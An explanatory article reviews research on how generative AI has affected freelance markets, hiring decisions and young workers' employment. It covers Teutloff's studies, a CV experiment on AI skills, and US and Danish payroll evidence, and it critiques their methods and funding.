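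Novices may have done worse since 2023. The Chinese business news site Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. It also cites the data firm Vollna's counts for 2025, which show declines of 32% in writing, 20% in translation and 27% in IT and networking. These figures are secondhand and have no control group. Because 11 of 12 categories shrank, AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

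Spending data can show whether a client who stops hiring has started paying for AI instead, which postings cannot. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of company spending, found that businesses that had spent more of their budget on online labor marketplaces were more likely to replace labor with AI. The most exposed businesses spent about three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from labor.

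The jobs that remain may also be going to different people. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) used 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 to measure how well freelancers' profiles predicted who got hired. In the work most exposed to AI, the predictive importance of education, experience and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while that of price rose by about 1.1%. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, cheaper freelancers in the most exposed jobs were winning 7.9% more contracts by the end of the period. The effects grew over time, which suggests that the market was still adjusting more than three years after the launch. But the profiles were all collected in March 2026, so the data leave out anyone who had already closed their account, possibly including many of the freelancers who lost the most work.

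## Research on AI skills and inequality since 2025

Since the ChatGPT study came out in January 2025, Teutloff has worked on who gains and who loses as AI spreads beyond freelancing. He has a grant for a European project on the subject, and has co-written a book chapter, a study based on a hiring experiment, and a review of research on AI and jobs. The chapter and the experiment use the term "AI skills" more broadly than his earlier study of pay did, to include the ability to use tools such as chatbots.

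### The AI Opportunity Observatory

In 2024 the Carlsberg Foundation awarded Teutloff DKK 1,128,638 (about €150,000) for the AI Opportunity Observatory, the project that funds his stay in Oxford. It aims to find out how AI affects workers, firms and regions in several European countries, and whether AI increases inequality between them. The plan was to use job vacancies, career platforms and surveys to build a dataset on AI-related skills and AI adoption, and to present the main findings on an interactive online dashboard.

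The career platforms could be the most useful part, because job postings show what employers want but not what happens to people whose skills lose value. If the platforms' data track the same people from job to job, they could show whether a translator, for example, finds other work and how long it takes.

The project does not seem to have released a dataset or dashboard under that name yet. The hiring experiment's acknowledgements include the Carlsberg grant, but the experiment studies individual job applicants and does not answer the questions about firms and regions.

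### Who gains from using AI

In September 2025, Teutloff and four co-authors, three of whom work at the ILO, posted *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst et al., 2025). *AI and jobs* reports that AI raised productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in workplace experiments, but that the gains went to different people in different settings.

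In a study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% among novices. Small-business owners in Kenya who got an AI adviser did not benefit on average. Revenue rose by about 15% for the stronger owners and fell by about 8% for the weaker ones, apparently because the weaker ones followed generic advice such as cutting prices.

The authors attribute some of these differences to task complexity, which they judge by how much knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other and how much context it needs. A task counts as complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. On simple tasks, AI tends to help weaker workers most, while results on complex tasks are mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so the popular idea that AI reduces inequality between workers is based on a narrow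 range of tasks.

Even on simple tasks, working faster with AI may not make a novice more employable. In one writing experiment, more than two-thirds of participants submitted ChatGPT's text unchanged. An employer could get that text without hiring a novice. This may be why experiments find large benefits for novices while the freelance study found relatively weak demand for them in complementary work.

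### The chapter on demand for AI skills

Stephany and Teutloff (2026) are more optimistic in *AI Skills Wanted*. They compare AI with the car and the computer, which changed existing jobs and created new ones. They use international job postings to show that demand for both technical AI skills and AI literacy has grown quickly and across many kinds of work.

The chapter is in *Degrees of Change*, edited by Juan Lavista Ferres, who leads Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. The institute also funded the hiring experiment. Microsoft's *Exploring what AI means for education and the next generation*, an article promoting the book, calls AI literacy a "core requirement" and cites a 23% wage premium for AI proficiency without naming the study behind it. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in this message. As with the 21% in Teutloff's earlier work, the skills themselves may not cause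 this premium.

More postings for AI skills don't necessarily mean more jobs overall. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite evidence from 2010 to 2018 that US firms exposed to AI hired more people for AI work while reducing their overall hiring. They also cite research by David Autor and co-authors, who found that in recent decades new kinds of work have added less demand for labor than automation has removed. The history of cars and computers is good evidence that AI will create some skilled jobs, but much weaker evidence that it will create enough of them or that the people who lose work will get them.

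### The hiring experiment

The earlier pay study could not separate the value of AI skills from other differences between workers. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* by using fictitious CVs. In August and September 2025, they recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and chose one candidate from each pair to interview, for a total of 22,195 choices.

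The researchers wrote the CVs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and randomly varied the AI skills on them. Some CVs listed no AI skills, some listed self-reported ones, and others listed a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a technology company or a university. The skills depended on the job: automated scheduling for office assistants, image generators for designers, and AI-assisted debugging for engineers.

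The paper reports 921 participants in Britain and 729 in the United States. These add up to 1,650, which is 75 short of the full sample of 1,725. The remaining 75 may be from Germany, which the abstract also mentions. The Oxford Internet Institute's page for the project, *Hire AI*, gives a total of 1,800 across the three countries.

AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Recruiters chose software engineers with AI skills over otherwise similar candidates without them about 60% to 71% of the time, and office assistants with AI skills 55% to 60% of the time. These rates would be 50% if recruiters did not care about AI. For graphic designers, certificates helped somewhat, but self-described AI skills made almost no difference. About 44% of the recruiters judging designers expressed negative views of AI skills, twice the share among those judging engineers.

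These figures come from an experiment in which recruiters had to choose between two CVs. Real employers can interview both candidates, so a real applicant should not expect the same increase. When the candidates were otherwise similar, the one without AI skills had no extra certificate of any kind, so some recruiters may simply have preferred the candidate with an additional qualification. The researchers gave some rivals a non-AI certificate, but only when the candidate with AI skills was older or less educated.

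For those two groups, the authors estimated a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. In outline:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × AI skill + γ × controls

Here *p* is the probability of an invitation, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. An AI skill multiplies the odds by e^β. The paper's coefficients imply these multipliers, compared with similar candidates without AI skills:

| AI skill | Older engineer | Older designer | Older office assistant | Less educated engineer | Less educated designer | Less educated office assistant |
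|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| LinkedIn certificate | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Company certificate | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| University certificate | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

For example, an office assistant aged about 60 with no AI skills had a 35% chance of being chosen over a candidate aged about 32. A company certificate would raise that chance to about 53%, enough to cancel the disadvantage. Older designers started lower, at about 30%, and gained less.

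The table does not support the paper's emphasis on certificates. The paper concludes that a university certificate clearly outweighed self-described skills for less educated office assistants, but the coefficients are 1.02 and 0.93, and the difference is smaller than either standard error. The other two certificates did worse than self-description in that group, and LinkedIn certificates did worse in all six groups. For most applicants in this experiment, mentioning relevant AI skills was about as good as having a certificate, although a real recruiter might later check the claim.

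The age penalty could be different for older applicants with long careers. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave older candidates about as many years of relevant experience as younger ones. For office assistants that meant three to five years, which is unusual at 60, so recruiters may have wondered what the person had been doing before.

Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly favored AI skills much more than those who rarely or never used it, which Stephany and colleagues call a "gatekeeper effect". But the researchers did not randomly assign recruiters to use AI, and frequent users may be enthusiastic about it for other reasons. Teaching recruiters to use chatbots might therefore change their choices less than the comparison suggests.

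The authors acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical and covered only three office occupations. Real applications may bring weaker results. For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, a British field experiment, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 applications for real vacancies and found that the value of AI qualifications depended heavily on the context. However, their data come from 2021, before most employers had any use for chatbot skills.

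### The case for retraining

Few of Teutloff's published opinions are his alone. In *The Winners and Losers of Generative AI in the Freelance Job Market* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute press release about the ChatGPT study, he said that AI tools create "challenges for workers" but also opportunities to make processes more efficient and develop new products and services. The statement is fairly cautious, and the opportunities he names are mostly for businesses.

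His co-authors were more reassuring. Braesemann described generative AI as the latest stage of a decades-old digital transformation, and del Rio-Chanona said the study suggested "a more balanced reality" than mass job losses. The release also says, without attribution, that ChatGPT is "not the big job killer many fear". It cites the rise in total demand for freelancers after ChatGPT's launch, but demand might have risen more without it.

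Teutloff's support for retraining appears in joint papers. Stephany and colleagues see a "compelling case" for public investment in AI literacy and suggest that mid-career training could be a cost-effective way to reduce unemployment. Their experiment did not train anyone or measure costs. It also shows the advantage of having AI skills when a rival does not, so if a government trained both candidates, each would again win half the time.

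Training could still be worthwhile if it made people better at their jobs, but the evidence on this is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study of Europe's previous wave of digitalization that found no sign that digital skills protected workers. According to that study, such skills may serve more as a signal to employers than as a source of productivity. The productivity gains in workplace experiments are a better argument for teaching people to use AI than the interview results, especially if the training also covers when to reject its advice.

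### Evidence from ordinary employment

Teutloff and his co-authors expected ordinary labor markets to follow the freelance market, but more slowly. The best evidence for this in the United States comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses the monthly pay records of millions of workers up to September 2025. The records come from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider.

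In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. The estimated relative decline for young workers was 16% after accounting for changes that affected everyone at the same firm. Pay changed little. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Young workers' employment grew in occupations where people mostly use it to assist with tasks.

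Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they excluded technology firms, and found that exposure to AI had not predicted young workers' employment before language models became common. They caution that other factors may have contributed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the study in which the decline was 13%, mention higher interest rates and economic uncertainty as possible causes. That figure is a relative fall in employment in exposed occupations, whether or not the employer used AI, but they wrongly describe it as a cut in hiring by companies that adopted AI.

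A study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which the review also covers, found that companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior workers after 2023, but their junior staff did not leave at a higher rate. A slower version of the pattern seen in freelance work would probably begin this way.

Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records, and their estimates rule out effects larger than about 1%. According to the review, chatbots saved users only about 3% of their time. The surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, so the results don't cover the effects of newer models.

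The forecast therefore looks partly right for the United States and unconfirmed for Denmark. The speed of change in freelance work and in regular employment is hard to compare, because the 24% fall in substitutable freelance work was a fall in new postings, while payroll data cover everyone who has a job. An equal fall in hiring would at first show up as a much smaller fall in employment. For example, if a company with 100 employees normally hires 20 people a year to replace those who leave, and it cuts hiring by 24%, it hires about 15 and still has 95 employees a year later.

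Experience offered little protection in substitutable freelance work, whereas older employees in exposed US occupations have kept their jobs. The pattern among employees is closer to that in complementary freelance work, where demand for novices weakened compared with unaffected work. Employees may be safer partly because they know their company's systems and colleagues, which freelancers on short projects have little chance to get to know.

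### Programming and more capable models

Much of the work labeled complementary in the ChatGPT study was programming, and the label was reasonable for ChatGPT as it was in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. Models have become much more capable since.

AI does not affect all of a programmer's tasks at once. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe two possibilities. If AI takes over the easier tasks, experts can concentrate on the difficult ones and may earn more. Pay may fall if AI takes over the difficult tasks, because more people can then do the job. The fall in employment among young software developers fits the first possibility, since beginners tend to get the easier tasks. But it is risky to assume that senior developers' jobs will stay safe, because the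 data end in September 2025 and the models have continued to improve.

Cheaper programming could also lead companies to order more software, and the extra demand might preserve jobs even where AI does most of the coding. Researchers can't predict this from a label based only on what a model can do. To repeat the freelance study today, they would need to relabel the programming clusters for current models and probably label beginners' and experts' work separately.
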